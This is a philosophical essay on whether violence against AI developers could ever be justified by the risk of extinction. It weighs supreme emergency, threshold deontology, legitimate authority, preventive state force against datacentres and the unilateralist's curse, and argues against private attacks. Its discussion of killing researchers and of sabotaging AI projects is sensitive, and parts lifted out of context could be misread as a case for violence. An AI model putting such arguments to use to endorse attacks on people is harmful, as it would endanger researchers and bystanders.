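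The exception was also brief. In July 1942 Churchill said that the Soviet Union's fighting and America's entry into the war had created other ways to win. Walzer thinks the bombing of cities should have stopped then, but it continued until 1945. The bombing killed some 300,000 Germans, and most of the civilians among them died after the emergency had passed. He also denies that there was a supreme emergency when the United States bombed Hiroshima, since it could have tried to negotiate with Japan instead of insisting on unconditional surrender.

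### Rights with a threshold

Some philosophers build a similar exception into their general moral theory. Deontologists hold that certain acts, such as killing an innocent person, can be wrong even when they would have the best results. Threshold deontologists, including the legal philosopher Michael Moore, think this is true only up to a point, after which the consequences decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, which Moore wrote with Larry Alexander, gives the example that torturing an innocent person might be wrong if it would save two lives but permissible if it would save a thousand. In some versions, the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so it takes much less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby.

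The main alternative is absolutism, which holds that a few rules have no exceptions. Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", and an existential risk could make that choice literal. Most people find absolutism hard to accept in such a case. Walzer accuses absolutists of refusing to think about what it would mean for the heavens to fall.

Threshold deontologists have to explain where the threshold lies and why it is, say, a thousand lives rather than nine hundred. In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Moore reports Alexander's complaint that thresholds are ad hoc, added only to escape devastating counterexamples. Thresholds can also have strange results. Suppose the threshold is a thousand lives and 999 people are in danger. A rescuer might be allowed to endanger one more person, because he could then kill an innocent person to save all thousand.

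These are good objections to the theory, but they do little to protect AI researchers. A threshold can be vague and still have clear cases on either side, and 8 billion lives are well past any likely threshold.

### Whether people would abuse the exception

A more practical objection is that people would use the exception when they shouldn't. *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* (Primoratz, 2011) discusses Stephen Nathanson, who rejects the exception for this sort of reason. He argues that people tend to see any grave threat as a supreme emergency. After the attacks of September 11, many Americans felt that their civilisation was in danger and that any means of defending it were justified, and he suspects that Osama bin Laden's supporters felt the same about the threat from America.

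C. A. J. Coady asks why Walzer offers the exception to states but not to other groups. If revolutionaries may use it, perhaps large companies or desperate individuals may too. But the exception is plausible only because it is rare, and extending it to each new group makes it less rare. Coady concludes that nobody should have it.

The debate about torture and Walzer's example both support their worry. Henry Shue, a prominent opponent of torture, once allowed that it might be permissible in extreme circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, some intellectuals readily accepted torture after 2001 in situations that often fell far short of a supreme emergency. Shue later criticised his own exception as belonging to "dreamland". In Walzer's example, Britain's leaders kept bombing cities for nearly three years after the emergency ended, and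 their policy set a precedent for the firebombing of Tokyo.

Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends Walzer's exception as a tightly limited one. Primoratz also accepts an exception, but a narrower one, only when a people faces extermination or expulsion from its land. He points out that the fear of abuse becomes less persuasive as the consequences of obeying the rule get worse. It would be a poor reason to give a people facing extermination if breaking the rule were their only hope. That seems right, but it supports an exception only for people who really are in that position, and Nathanson argues that many others will think they are.

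### Applying the tests to existential risk

In a later essay that Primoratz quotes, Walzer calls the end of a community the greatest loss we can imagine, apart from the destruction of humanity. So anyone who accepts his exception for Britain should accept that a real threat of extinction could be grave enough to pass the first test.

The danger's closeness is more doubtful. Some people expect an AI catastrophe within a few years, while others think it is decades away or will never happen. Walzer wrote that Britain's bombing of German cities became easier to justify the more certain a German victory seemed without it, so a 10% chance of extinction would be a weaker case for violence than near certainty. A catastrophe might come without warning, but closeness matters to Walzer partly because it leaves no time for other measures, and in late 2026 Congress still had time to consider a ban on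 superintelligence.

People can also misjudge such a danger in good faith. Walzer thinks the scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb faced a supreme emergency, because they feared Nazi Germany would build one first. In November 1944 they learned that German scientists had made little progress. By then they had nearly finished the bomb, and they could not stop their government from using it on Japan. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail, he would "never have lifted a finger".

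An attacker would have even more trouble showing that violence would work. A supreme emergency removes the protection that innocent people normally have, but Walzer still requires a reason to think that killing them would help. He supposes that Germany's defeat would have been much less likely without the bombing. Primoratz thinks even this is too permissive, and requires very strong reasons to believe that killing civilians will succeed and that nothing else will. Killing a researcher whom others would replace fails both standards. Britain itself may have misjudged what would work, even though its government had scientists and military planners to advise it, and an individual who decides to attack an AI company has much less information and advice. Walzer reports that many experts now think the war might have ended sooner if the bombers had concentrated on targets such as oil refineries.

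Who may use the exception is also disputed. Walzer wrote about political communities and the leaders who act for them. He says that individuals defending themselves "can only attack their attackers", even when their lives depend on it, though he admits that he isn't sure why communities should be allowed more. A defender of violence could adapt Coady's question and ask why a government may kill innocent people to save one nation if nobody else may do so to save every nation. Walzer did later accept that a group without a state might be justified in using terrorism to prevent genocide, but he thought no recent terrorists had faced that threat. Even so, a group defending its own people has some connection with those it claims to represent, while a lone attacker who claims to represent humanity needs some other basis for his authority.

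*Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* considers whether the exception should apply neutrally, so that one's enemies could use it too. If it does, people who want AI to advance faster could also claim it. Some of them argue that anyone who delays AI is a murderer because AI will cure diseases, and a few have called for violence on that basis. They would be wrong to think this argument justified violence, and an attacker trying to stop AI would be wrong too, though both would be equally sure that the exception applied to them.

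### If violence did work

After the attack on Sam Altman's home, some critics claimed that people who condemned it as useless would have approved if it had worked. This raises the question of whether violence would be right if it could prevent extinction.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks AI is likely to kill everyone, but he denies that higher stakes change what is moral. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, he writes that violence against people like Altman "would be immoral even if it were effective". He offers little argument for this view because he thinks nearly everyone already agrees with it. He makes an exception for the state's enforcement of the law. One of his readers objected that rebels against a corrupt state have to use violence. This is a fair objection to the claim that political violence is never acceptable, but it does not show that violence is acceptable against a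 company that voters could still regulate.

Another answer is that people who reason their way to such an exception are usually mistaken. According to a comment on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, someone asked Eliezer Yudkowsky whether terrorism would be worth it if it could stop AI. He replied that he had not said that, and linked to his essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". The essay argues that people should not trust their own conclusion that a harmful act serves the greater good, because human minds are too prone to self-serving error.

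Some opponents of violence give a third answer, which is that violence could be right in an imaginary case that nobody will ever face. Suppose a man is about to switch on a machine that he knows will kill everyone tonight. Nobody else can ever build another one. He won't listen to reason, and there is no time to call the police. If a bystander shoots him, this will certainly stop him and will harm nobody else.

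On the third view, the bystander may shoot. Many absolutists would agree, because their rule protects innocent people and this man is knowingly about to commit murder. Taken literally, Mowshowitz's "no exceptions" would forbid it, but he was writing about political violence and might not count this shooting as political. Someone who gives Yudkowsky's answer could accept that the bystander does no wrong, since the case rules out any mistake, but would add that real people who believe they are in this position are almost always mistaken, so they should not act on the belief.

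Now suppose that the only way to stop the machine will also kill a neighbour asleep next door. Absolutists disagree about whether their rule covers deaths that the bystander foresees but does not intend. If it does, he must let everyone die, including the neighbour. Threshold deontologists would let him act. Some other deontologists think it is permissible to hasten a death that is coming anyway, as when everyone in a lifeboat will die unless they kill and eat one person aboard. The case for an exception is very strong here, but it depends on the neighbour being certain to die anyway. If the machine had only a 10% chance of killing everyone, the neighbour would probably live unless the bystander acted.

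In the first version, the shooting is permissible mainly because the deaths are otherwise certain, they have a single cause and there is no other way to prevent them. The number of people in danger matters less. The bystander could still shoot the man about to switch on the machine if it would kill only one stranger. But if a second man, whom the bystander could not stop, were at an identical machine, shooting the first would save nobody, even with 8 billion lives at stake. The real situation meets none of the three conditions. Experts disagree about the danger, several companies are building similar systems, and there are still laws and treaties to try. The imaginary case also leaves out the backlash to violence, which could make extinction more likely.

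### The worry about arguing from futility

Yudkowsky argues mainly that violence would not work. He explains that a moral argument would persuade only some readers, whereas futility is a reason for all of them. One of his readers reported that long explanations of why terrorism would fail make some people uneasy, because they expect to hear simply that terrorism is wrong. A speaker who mentions only futility can sound as though he would support an attack that worked.

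Mowshowitz thinks this suspicion is unfair. He says people focus on whether violence would work because its immorality hardly needs stating. He compares the demand that they also condemn violence in a hypothetical case where it would work to asking a partner, "would you still love me if I was a worm?" and being upset at having had to ask.

He is right that silence about an imaginary case is not an admission of support for violence. But the worry is partly justified, since someone who rejects violence only because it would fail has no reason left to reject it once he thinks he has found an attack that would succeed. The case for expecting failure would also be weaker if one company moved far ahead of its rivals, because it would be less clear that others would quickly replace its work.

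Futility is also a moral reason not to use violence. A surgeon who refuses to amputate a healthy leg because it would do no good thinks that cutting off someone's leg needs a justification and that here there isn't one. In the same way, someone who kills a researcher without making anyone safer has wronged that researcher, as well as chosen a bad strategy. An attack that would probably work is still open to other objections, because it could kill people who are not liable and the attacker would be deciding for 8 billion people who had not asked him to.

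## Who has the authority to use force

Under just war ethics, a person who kills on behalf of 8 billion people without asking them lacks legitimate authority. Augustine and Aquinas put this condition first, as Parry (2017) notes in *Legitimate Authority and the Ethics of War*. In medieval Europe, kings, nobles and cities had overlapping claims to rule, and people needed to know which of them could go to war. According to Braun, Aquinas answered that only those responsible for the common good of a political community may do so. Aquinas adds that a private person may not call the people together to fight.

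Many philosophers now think just war ethics should drop the legitimate authority condition, so anyone who relies on it to rule out private violence has to explain what it is for.

### Reasons for requiring authority

One reason is that people have a say in their own defence. The shopkeeper who begged his customers not to resist a robber had a right to decide how much risk to run to protect his own money. Parry suggests that authority in war could work the same way, so that a government or a rebel army may fight for people only if those people have authorised it.

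People with the authority to use force also have to answer for their decisions. Voters can remove a government after a bad war, and a court can try a police officer who shoots the wrong man. A private attacker may go to prison afterwards, but nobody can question his evidence or overrule him before he acts. The philosopher Jordy Rocheleau thinks institutions and procedures make decisions about war more reliable. This is plausible, because a cabinet that has to persuade a parliament must show its evidence to people who may not want to believe it.

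Another reason is coordination. Parry borrows the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that one person has authority over others if they would act better by following his orders than by trusting their own judgement. This is often true when people have to act together. If two groups separately try to rescue the same hostages, one may open fire while the other is negotiating. Similarly, someone who attacked an AI company during treaty talks could damage those talks.

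The oldest worry is private war. If anyone who is sure of his cause may fight, so may his enemies, who will usually be just as sure of theirs. Braun objects that letting any individual wage war conflicts with the just war tradition's concern for restraint.

### The case against the requirement

Cécile Fabre rejects the requirement of legitimate authority in her book *Cosmopolitan War* and concludes that individuals can wage war "in a private capacity". Steinhoff (2007) calls every individual a legitimate authority, with the right in some circumstances to declare war on a state. Reitberger (2013), in *License to kill*, derives a right to wage war partly from the right of self-defence, and thinks just war theory might be better without the requirement.

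Critics of the authority requirement start from self-defence, which needs nobody's permission. If one neighbour may help a man facing a knife, so may a thousand, and a war can consist of many such acts. It is hard to see at what number they would start to need permission. The requirement also seems cruel to people whose own government is trying to exterminate them, since only that government could authorise their defence.

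These are strong arguments, but they remove only one condition. As Parry explains, philosophers of this school still allow killing only if the person killed is liable or the killing is the lesser evil. They also accept that a group's size and organisation matter, because these affect its chances of success. Fabre's and Steinhoff's arguments therefore don't justify violence by a lone attacker who would change nothing.

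According to Steinhoff's *Finlay on Legitimate Authority* (2014), Christopher Finlay thinks that non-state groups need moral authority when they claim to act for victims of injustice, and that they must meet stricter requirements than states. Steinhoff criticises this view, partly because it gives states a special status that lets even soldiers on the aggressor's side fight under the conventions of war.

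In *Authorization and The Morality of War*, Lazar argues that a lack of authorisation counts against a war's proportionality. The same war could therefore be proportionate if a democracy fought it with its people's backing, but disproportionate if a small group fought it without any. This seems the most plausible view, because it does not require people facing genocide to hold a vote before defending themselves. However, a large enough benefit could outweigh the lack of authorisation, so on Lazar's view that lack alone might not rule out violence by someone who really could prevent extinction.

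### Acting for all of humanity

Authority matters more when an attacker claims to defend everyone, because if he is wrong about how to save humanity, most of the consequences fall on people who never agreed to let him try.

An attacker might reply that he doesn't need everyone's agreement. Parry describes ten members of a religious group whose kidnappers are torturing them. Rachael, who has a rifle, can save them all by shooting the kidnappers. Two of the captives want her to, but the other eight refuse because they are committed to nonviolence. Parry thinks she is permitted to shoot, since the eight can turn down a rescue for themselves but not for the other two. By the same reasoning, the attacker could say he acts for the few people who want his help, including himself.

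But Rachael's shots do not endanger the eight. Suppose instead there was a serious chance that she would miss and the kidnappers would then kill all ten. The eight would have a much stronger objection, because she would be risking their lives for a rescue they had refused. Parry makes a related point about wars, which impose serious risks on the people they are supposed to help. Violence against AI developers resembles the second version of the case, because a backlash could make extinction more likely for everyone. Even people who share the attacker's fears have not asked him to act. Those who signed the petition against superintelligence wanted a prohibition.

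It is also unclear whose consent would count. Parry imagines that the Welsh are violently oppressing the Scots and that France is thinking of intervening. He doubts that the English should be able to veto the rescue merely because they live in the same country, and he thinks the oppressors should have no say. But he warns against ignoring bystanders whom the intervention might harm. In the case of an existential risk, those bystanders are almost everyone, including people who hope AI will cure their illnesses.

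AI companies have not asked for everyone's consent either, as a defender of violence could point out. This is a fair complaint, perhaps the best one against them, and it supports putting their work under public control. But it does not mean that a private attacker has everyone's consent.

### Force that people can predict and avoid

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky distinguishes lawful from unlawful force by whether people can predict and avoid it, rather than whether they consent to it. He starts from the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head. Yudkowsky agrees that law rests on force, but notes that a taxpayer knows he can pay and not get shot. In a well-run state, force comes from a short list of sources whose rules people can learn. They cannot avoid unlawful force this way, because nobody can learn the rules of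 every stranger who might decide to attack them.

Yudkowsky applies this distinction to Altman, who he thinks should have to fear force only from his country, state, county and city. Altman could avoid that force by obeying a law against building superintelligence. Yudkowsky admits that predictable force can still be terribly unjust, as when a peasant has to hand over two thirds of his harvest. The distinction therefore shows that lawful force has an advantage over private violence, but it doesn't show that every law is good.

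One reader accepts that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but denies that only states can provide it. He thinks Parliament was justified in fighting King Charles I in the English Civil War of the 1640s because it was loyal to norms the king was breaking, not because it was part of the state. He adds that states can be capricious too, especially when their leaders make exceptions to their own rules.

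This is a good objection to anyone who treats whatever a state does as lawful. But Parliament was very different from a lone attacker. It was an old assembly with elected members, and it debated its decisions in public institutions, levied taxes and gave orders that people could obey. Its claim to authority weakened when it lost some of these features. In December 1648, soldiers kept out the members who wanted to keep negotiating with the king. The few who remained set up the court that condemned him, and they could hardly claim to speak for the country.

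It is harder to say what people may do if the law refuses to act. Rocheleau allows lower authorities to authorise force when higher ones fail, but requires a separate justification for each step down. If the United Nations did nothing about a dangerous AI project, the next step might be a group of states, and then a single state. A private citizen would be much further down, and would have to explain why every authority above them had failed. A legislature that debates a ban and votes it down hasn't failed in this sense, because it has made a decision, perhaps a disastrous one, that its opponents can try to reverse.

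If they ran out of time, the legislature would bear much of the blame for what followed, but its failure would not give a citizen other people's consent.

### The African National Congress

People who cannot vote have a stronger claim to act without a government's permission. In South Africa in 1960, Africans made up about 70% of the population but could not vote for the country's government. That March, police killed 69 people at a protest in Sharpeville. The government then banned the African National Congress (ANC), which had campaigned without violence since 1912. When its leaders called a nationwide strike in May 1961, the government mobilised the army. That December, Umkhonto we Sizwe, a new organisation linked to the ANC, began a campaign of sabotage.

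Nelson Mandela, one of its founders, defended this decision in his statement from the dock at the Rivonia trial in April 1964. He argued that the government had used legislation to close every lawful means of opposition. He also appealed to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which bases a government's authority on the will of the people. According to Mandela, the founders considered sabotage, guerrilla warfare, terrorism and open revolution. They chose to try sabotage first because it did not involve loss of life and offered the best hope for later race relations, and they ordered their members not to injure or kill anyone.

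Mandela said that the ANC could not simply take up sabotage in its members' name, because they had joined an organisation with an express policy of nonviolence. Its leaders agreed only to stop disapproving of properly controlled sabotage and not to discipline members who took part.

This is a hard case for anyone who thinks that only governments can authorise force. The ANC had a far better claim to speak for Black South Africans than a parliament they could not elect. Its claim was imperfect because its leaders could not consult the whole population about the new policy, or even debate it openly, but the government had made this impossible. Lazar's view handles the case well, because the missing authorisation would count against using force without ruling it out.

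The ANC's authority also could not justify everything done in its name. Umkhonto we Sizwe later killed civilians. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated the crimes of the apartheid years, accepted that the struggle against apartheid was legitimate but still held the ANC accountable for gross violations of human rights.

In a democracy, an opponent of AI can do nearly everything that South African law denied to Mandela. He can vote, publish his views, found a party and sue a company. He may lose, partly because rich companies can spend more on lobbying than he can. But members of the US Congress have already proposed what he wants, and he is free to persuade others to support them. If he turns to violence, he also overrides fellow citizens who have the same vote as he does, whereas the ANC was resisting a minority that had denied most of the country the vote.

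The contrast is weaker for people who live elsewhere. Kenyans cannot vote in American elections, and Chinese citizens cannot vote out their own government, although an AI catastrophe in the United States or China could kill them all. Future generations cannot vote anywhere. These people can fairly complain that they are not represented, and an international treaty might partly address that, but they did not choose the attacker to represent them either.

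### Whether states may use force

If governments have authority that individuals lack, they might be entitled to use force against dangerous AI projects. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide ban on large AI training runs and wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he gives the example of North Korea stealing chips and building a datacentre outside international supervision. The United States and China would tell North Korea how frightened they were and ask it to shut the datacentre down. If diplomacy failed, they would destroy the datacentre with conventional weapons, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. Yudkowsky wants governments to state this threat plainly in advance, because he thinks many wars have begun when one side failed to foresee how the other would respond.

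His proposal differs from private violence both in who would use force and in what that force would achieve, though some critics read it as a disguised call for such violence. An airstrike of this kind would protect a ban that had already stopped everyone else. A man who attacked one datacentre would have no such ban to protect, because all the others would still be running.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has turned the idea into a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the computing power anyone may use to train an AI. Members could use force against a violator only if they had credible evidence and force was necessary and proportionate. Outside emergencies, they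 would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. They would have to publish their reasons and the conditions under which they would stop, and they could not use the danger as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government.

These rules closely follow the conditions of just war ethics, but they have two weaknesses. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that reviews each use of force, so they would sometimes be judging themselves. The draft also allows force against countries that never joined or have withdrawn. Treaties do not normally bind countries that have not agreed to them, so the coalition would need another justification, such as self-defence.

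In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on threats instead of a treaty. They expect that states would sabotage a rival's bid to dominate them through AI, and that the fear of sabotage could deter such bids. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that states build datacentres far from cities and make clear how they would escalate.

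The case for letting states sabotage rivals' AI projects rests on more than preventing extinction. A state might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, but it might also succeed and become powerful enough to threaten its rivals' survival. A reader could accept force against the first danger but not the second, because accepting it against the second would let any country that fell behind claim a right to sabotage the leader. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that such an arrangement would be stable and rate the risk of war as high. Security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and disrupt the work.

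### International law and preventive war

The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other, except in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorises it. Training an AI is not an armed attack, but Scher and colleagues still appeal to the right of self-defence. They argue that superintelligence would threaten every state and could arrive so fast that states may have to act first. Their precedents include the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. Such examples are better evidence of how states act than of what the law allows. The Security Council condemned Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, for example.

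The Council could authorise force against a dangerous AI project. But as Johnstone (2024) points out, the veto prevents it from doing so against any of its five permanent members. These include the United States and China, the two countries that lead the world in AI. The Charter also forbids threats of force, so a state cannot lawfully deter a project by threatening sabotage that would amount to force.

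Preventive war is war against a threat that is not yet imminent. The legal philosopher David Luban (2016), in an essay first published in 2004, argues that changing the law to give a general permission for such wars would justify too many of them. If the United States could attack a Chinese AI laboratory because it might endanger humanity, China could attack an American one for the same reason, and each would have a motive to strike first.

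Luban would allow a narrower exception for serious threats from rogue states. But he excludes threats whose seriousness does not depend on the target's intentional actions, which might rule out force against a peaceful country whose AI could cause a catastrophe by accident. A supporter of airstrikes could answer that a country acts intentionally if it continues after repeated warnings. That seems reasonable, and it gives states a strong reason to agree on the rules and issue the warnings before using force.

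Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane are more willing to permit preventive force, provided that the states proposing it are accountable. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), they propose that those states present their evidence to the Security Council and agree in advance to let an impartial body judge them afterwards. States found to have misrepresented the danger or used too much force would face sanctions, and states that had wrongly opposed the action could face them too. If the Council blocked the proposal, its supporters could take it to a coalition of democratic states.

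The scheme would be harder to apply to AI than to nuclear weapons. After a strike, inspectors might be able to tell whether a country had broken a limit on training, but not whether the AI it was building would have killed anyone. They could still check whether the attackers had been honest about their evidence and had tried other measures first. No comparable body could hold a private attacker to promises made in advance. A coalition of democracies would also exclude China, and any worldwide limit on AI would need China's cooperation.

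A state with the authority to use force can still fail the other just war conditions. An airstrike on a datacentre could kill cleaners and guards who are not liable to be killed, and it could start a larger war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strike carries a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill a billion people, which is 10 million expected deaths. If the datacentre had a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people, destroying it would prevent 800 million expected deaths. If the chance were only 0.1%, destroying it would prevent 8 million, fewer than the strike would be expected to cause.

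Governments can also be wrong about the danger itself. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Congress and the British House of Commons voted to allow the use of force, largely because of weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have.

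## Uncertainty, error and acting alone

The legislators who voted for the Iraq war had advice from intelligence agencies and months of public debate, and they were still wrong about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Someone who plans violence alone has neither, and he could be wrong about whether the catastrophe will come, whether his act would make it less likely, and whether the act is permissible.

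Someone who is certain of the catastrophe may still not know whether violence would help. Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, gives the example of a plant with yellow leaves and limp stems, which may have had too much water or too little. The gardener knows that the plant will die if she does nothing, but not whether watering it would save it or kill it faster. Similarly, a person could be sure that AI will cause extinction unless something changes, but not know whether killing a researcher would slow the work or speed it up.

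Certainty would give him a just cause, but it would not make his act permissible. Even if he also knew that an attack would slow the work, he would have to decide whether the researcher was liable to be killed. McMahan's and Quong's theories can imply different answers, and no evidence about AI would show which theory is right.

### What experts believe about the danger

AI researchers disagree widely about the danger. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of those in the latest survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The best-known estimates of the risk come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer to one question, about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of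 human power, was 5%, and that much higher answers from a minority raised the mean to 16.2%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, three of the survey's four wordings produced a median of 5% and the other produced 10%.

Answers depend heavily on who is asked. When the organisers of a Harvard event on the subject asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the mean answer was 50.5%, probably in part because worried people are more likely to attend. Prominent individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky at over 95% and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, and notes that others put the risk close to zero. It warns that many of these people give no time frame and mean different things by "doom".

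Some of the highest estimates also depend on what governments do. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who believes that figure has a very strong reason to want regulation. The figure does not estimate what violence would achieve, and none of these surveys covered that question.

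### How much evidence killing requires

Lazar (2018), in *In dubious battle*, concludes that requiring certainty beyond reasonable doubt for defensive killing faces insurmountable obstacles. The requirement seems natural because criminal courts must meet it to convict, and we might expect at least as much certainty from someone who kills without a trial. But Lazar thinks it more promising to combine moral rules against killing with decision theory, which weighs the possible outcomes of an act by their probabilities.

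Suppose a man is pointing a gun at a stranger, and a bystander who can shoot him is not sure whether he is a murderer or an actor. Assume that killing an innocent person is ten times as bad as failing to save one, that the death of a real murderer does not count against shooting, and that the shot is sure to stop him. The bystander may then shoot only if she is at least 91% sure that the man is a murderer. If he is pointing the gun at five people, she needs to be only 67% sure.

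The example assumes that shooting the man will save the people in front of him, but an attack on an AI researcher might raise the risk of extinction. A defender of violence might welcome the example's approach because, with 8 billion lives at stake, the required confidence would fall almost to zero. But if the attack raised the risk, those stakes would count against it.

Lazar also argues that killing an innocent person is more seriously wrong the more likely the killer thought it was that she would do so. In *Risky Killing* (2017), he imagines Allie, a demolition worker who blows up a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, she thought there was a 1% chance that someone was there. In another, she had heard a voice that might have been a television, and thought the chance was 80%. Lazar thinks the second killing is worse, and not only because Allie is more to blame.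 By going ahead at 80%, she treats avoiding an innocent death as worth at most 1.25 times the profit from the demolition. She also makes Bruce's survival depend much more on luck.

Lazar's argument counts against an attacker who suspects that the researcher may not be liable but kills him anyway. It is weaker against a fanatic, because Lazar uses the killer's own probabilities, provided they are sincere and sane. On this account, a man who had wrongly convinced himself that every AI researcher was liable would be taking only a small risk of killing someone who was not.

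A standard based on evidence would deal with him better. According to *Reasonable Mistakes and Regulative Norms* (2017), the rules for defensive force have to balance defenders' security against other people's claim to live without fear of being harmed by mistake. A rule that let people kill whenever they personally judged someone's work to be a threat to humanity would badly fail to protect that claim, because virologists and nuclear engineers would have as much to fear as AI researchers.

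### The unilateralist's curse

An attacker has a further reason to distrust his own judgement if other people with similar fears have decided against violence. When many people could each do something harmful alone, it tends to happen, because only the most mistaken of them needs to act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine that twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that it would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and does it anyway. In a real example they give, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the nineteenth century, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did so, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and devastated large areas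 of farmland.

To see how the curse works, suppose that N people could each carry out an act that would in fact do harm. They all want what is best for everyone, but they have to estimate whether the act would help, and their estimates contain random errors. Let p be the chance that any one of them wrongly concludes that it would help. Each person then has a 1 − p chance of avoiding the mistake. If their errors are independent, the chance that all of them avoid it is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one person acts is:

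1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people could each commit an act of violence, and that each has a 0.5% chance of wrongly judging it justified. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. If each person were ten times less likely to make it, the chance would still be about 39%.

In reality the errors would not be independent, because people who fear the same catastrophe often read the same arguments. The 99% is therefore too high, but when one person makes the mistake, others are more likely to make it too. The calculation assumes that the violence would do harm, so it can't prove that it would. It does show that an attacker can be almost certain to emerge from a group of sincere and mostly sensible people.

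A would-be attacker should also treat other people's disagreement as evidence that he may be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues compare him to the winner of an auction, who has often paid too much because the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. Sensible bidders allow for this by bidding less than they think the item is worth. Similarly, if only one person in 1,000 thinks violence would help, he may have noticed something the rest missed, but he is more likely to have made a mistake.

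### Deferring to other people

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid the curse. People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, which may show the most optimistic person where he went wrong. But someone planning a crime can't discuss it openly, so he misses criticism from people who disagree. People can also lower their estimates to allow for the curse, as sensible bidders do, though Bostrom and colleagues doubt that most people could do the necessary calculations.

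Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people defer to the group in what they do, even if they keep their own opinions. They could follow existing laws and institutions, hold a vote, or act only if they think a majority would approve. In 1974, American microbiologists worried about recombinant DNA experiments agreed to stop them until scientists could discuss the risks. The pause held until a conference the next year produced guidelines. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether a vote should include only the people able to act or everyone affected. An attacker would probably lose either vote, since even the groups that campaign against AI risk condemned the attack on Altman's home.

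A defender of violence could point out that AI companies also act unilaterally. If several companies can each build a dangerous system, the one that most underestimates the danger may build it first. This is a good criticism of the companies and a reason to want rules that bind all of them. An attacker who acts on his own judgement adds another unilateral decision without correcting theirs.

Deference can also hold back progress. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals whom most of their contemporaries opposed, and an online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, makes this objection to their principle. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They respond that people may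 remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote including the public might have supported Ellsberg.

The objection shows that nobody should always defer, but it gives little support to killing. Ellsberg gave other people information and left them to decide what to do about it. If publishing the documents had been a mistake, it would have been a serious one, but he had not set out to kill anybody.

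### Self-serving reasons

Random errors are enough to produce the unilateralist's curse, even if no one is biased or selfish. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that people are also biased. He suggests that humans evolved to think they are breaking rules for everyone's benefit when they are benefiting themselves. A revolutionary may sincerely believe that he would rule better than the corrupt people in power, and then become corrupt once he replaces them. Yudkowsky compares the human mind to "corrupted hardware", which produces wrong answers that look right to the person relying on them.

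He concludes that people need rules that hold even when breaking them seems beneficial, such as a ban on murder even when it would help the whole tribe. A rule against only those murders that merely seem beneficial would not work, because the murderer would reply that his really is.

Yudkowsky still thinks consequences are what ultimately matter. He supports the rule because people who think the end justifies the means tend to do terrible things, and he would not apply it to an AI that judged consequences reliably. He also thinks people sometimes have to make choices like whether to kill one person to save five, so he calls it a dodge to refuse to answer on the grounds that no human could be certain enough of the facts.

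Yudkowsky's evolutionary explanation is speculative, and it fits a politician seizing power better than an attacker who expects to spend his life in prison. But an attacker may want something other than power. He may want to be the hero who saved humanity, or he may be angry and want a respectable reason to hurt someone. It is therefore sound advice to distrust a justification that suits one's own wishes, even if Yudkowsky is wrong about where the bias came from.

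### What if everyone who was certain acted?

Another test of the argument from catastrophe is to ask what would happen if everyone with the same kind of reason acted on it. People have been certain that nuclear weapons, genetic engineering, vaccines and many other things would ruin humanity. Suppose that twenty groups each expect a different technology to destroy humanity, and only one is right. If they all turn to violence, nineteen will kill people to prevent catastrophes that were never going to happen. The twentieth is right about the danger, but its violence may still fail to prevent it.

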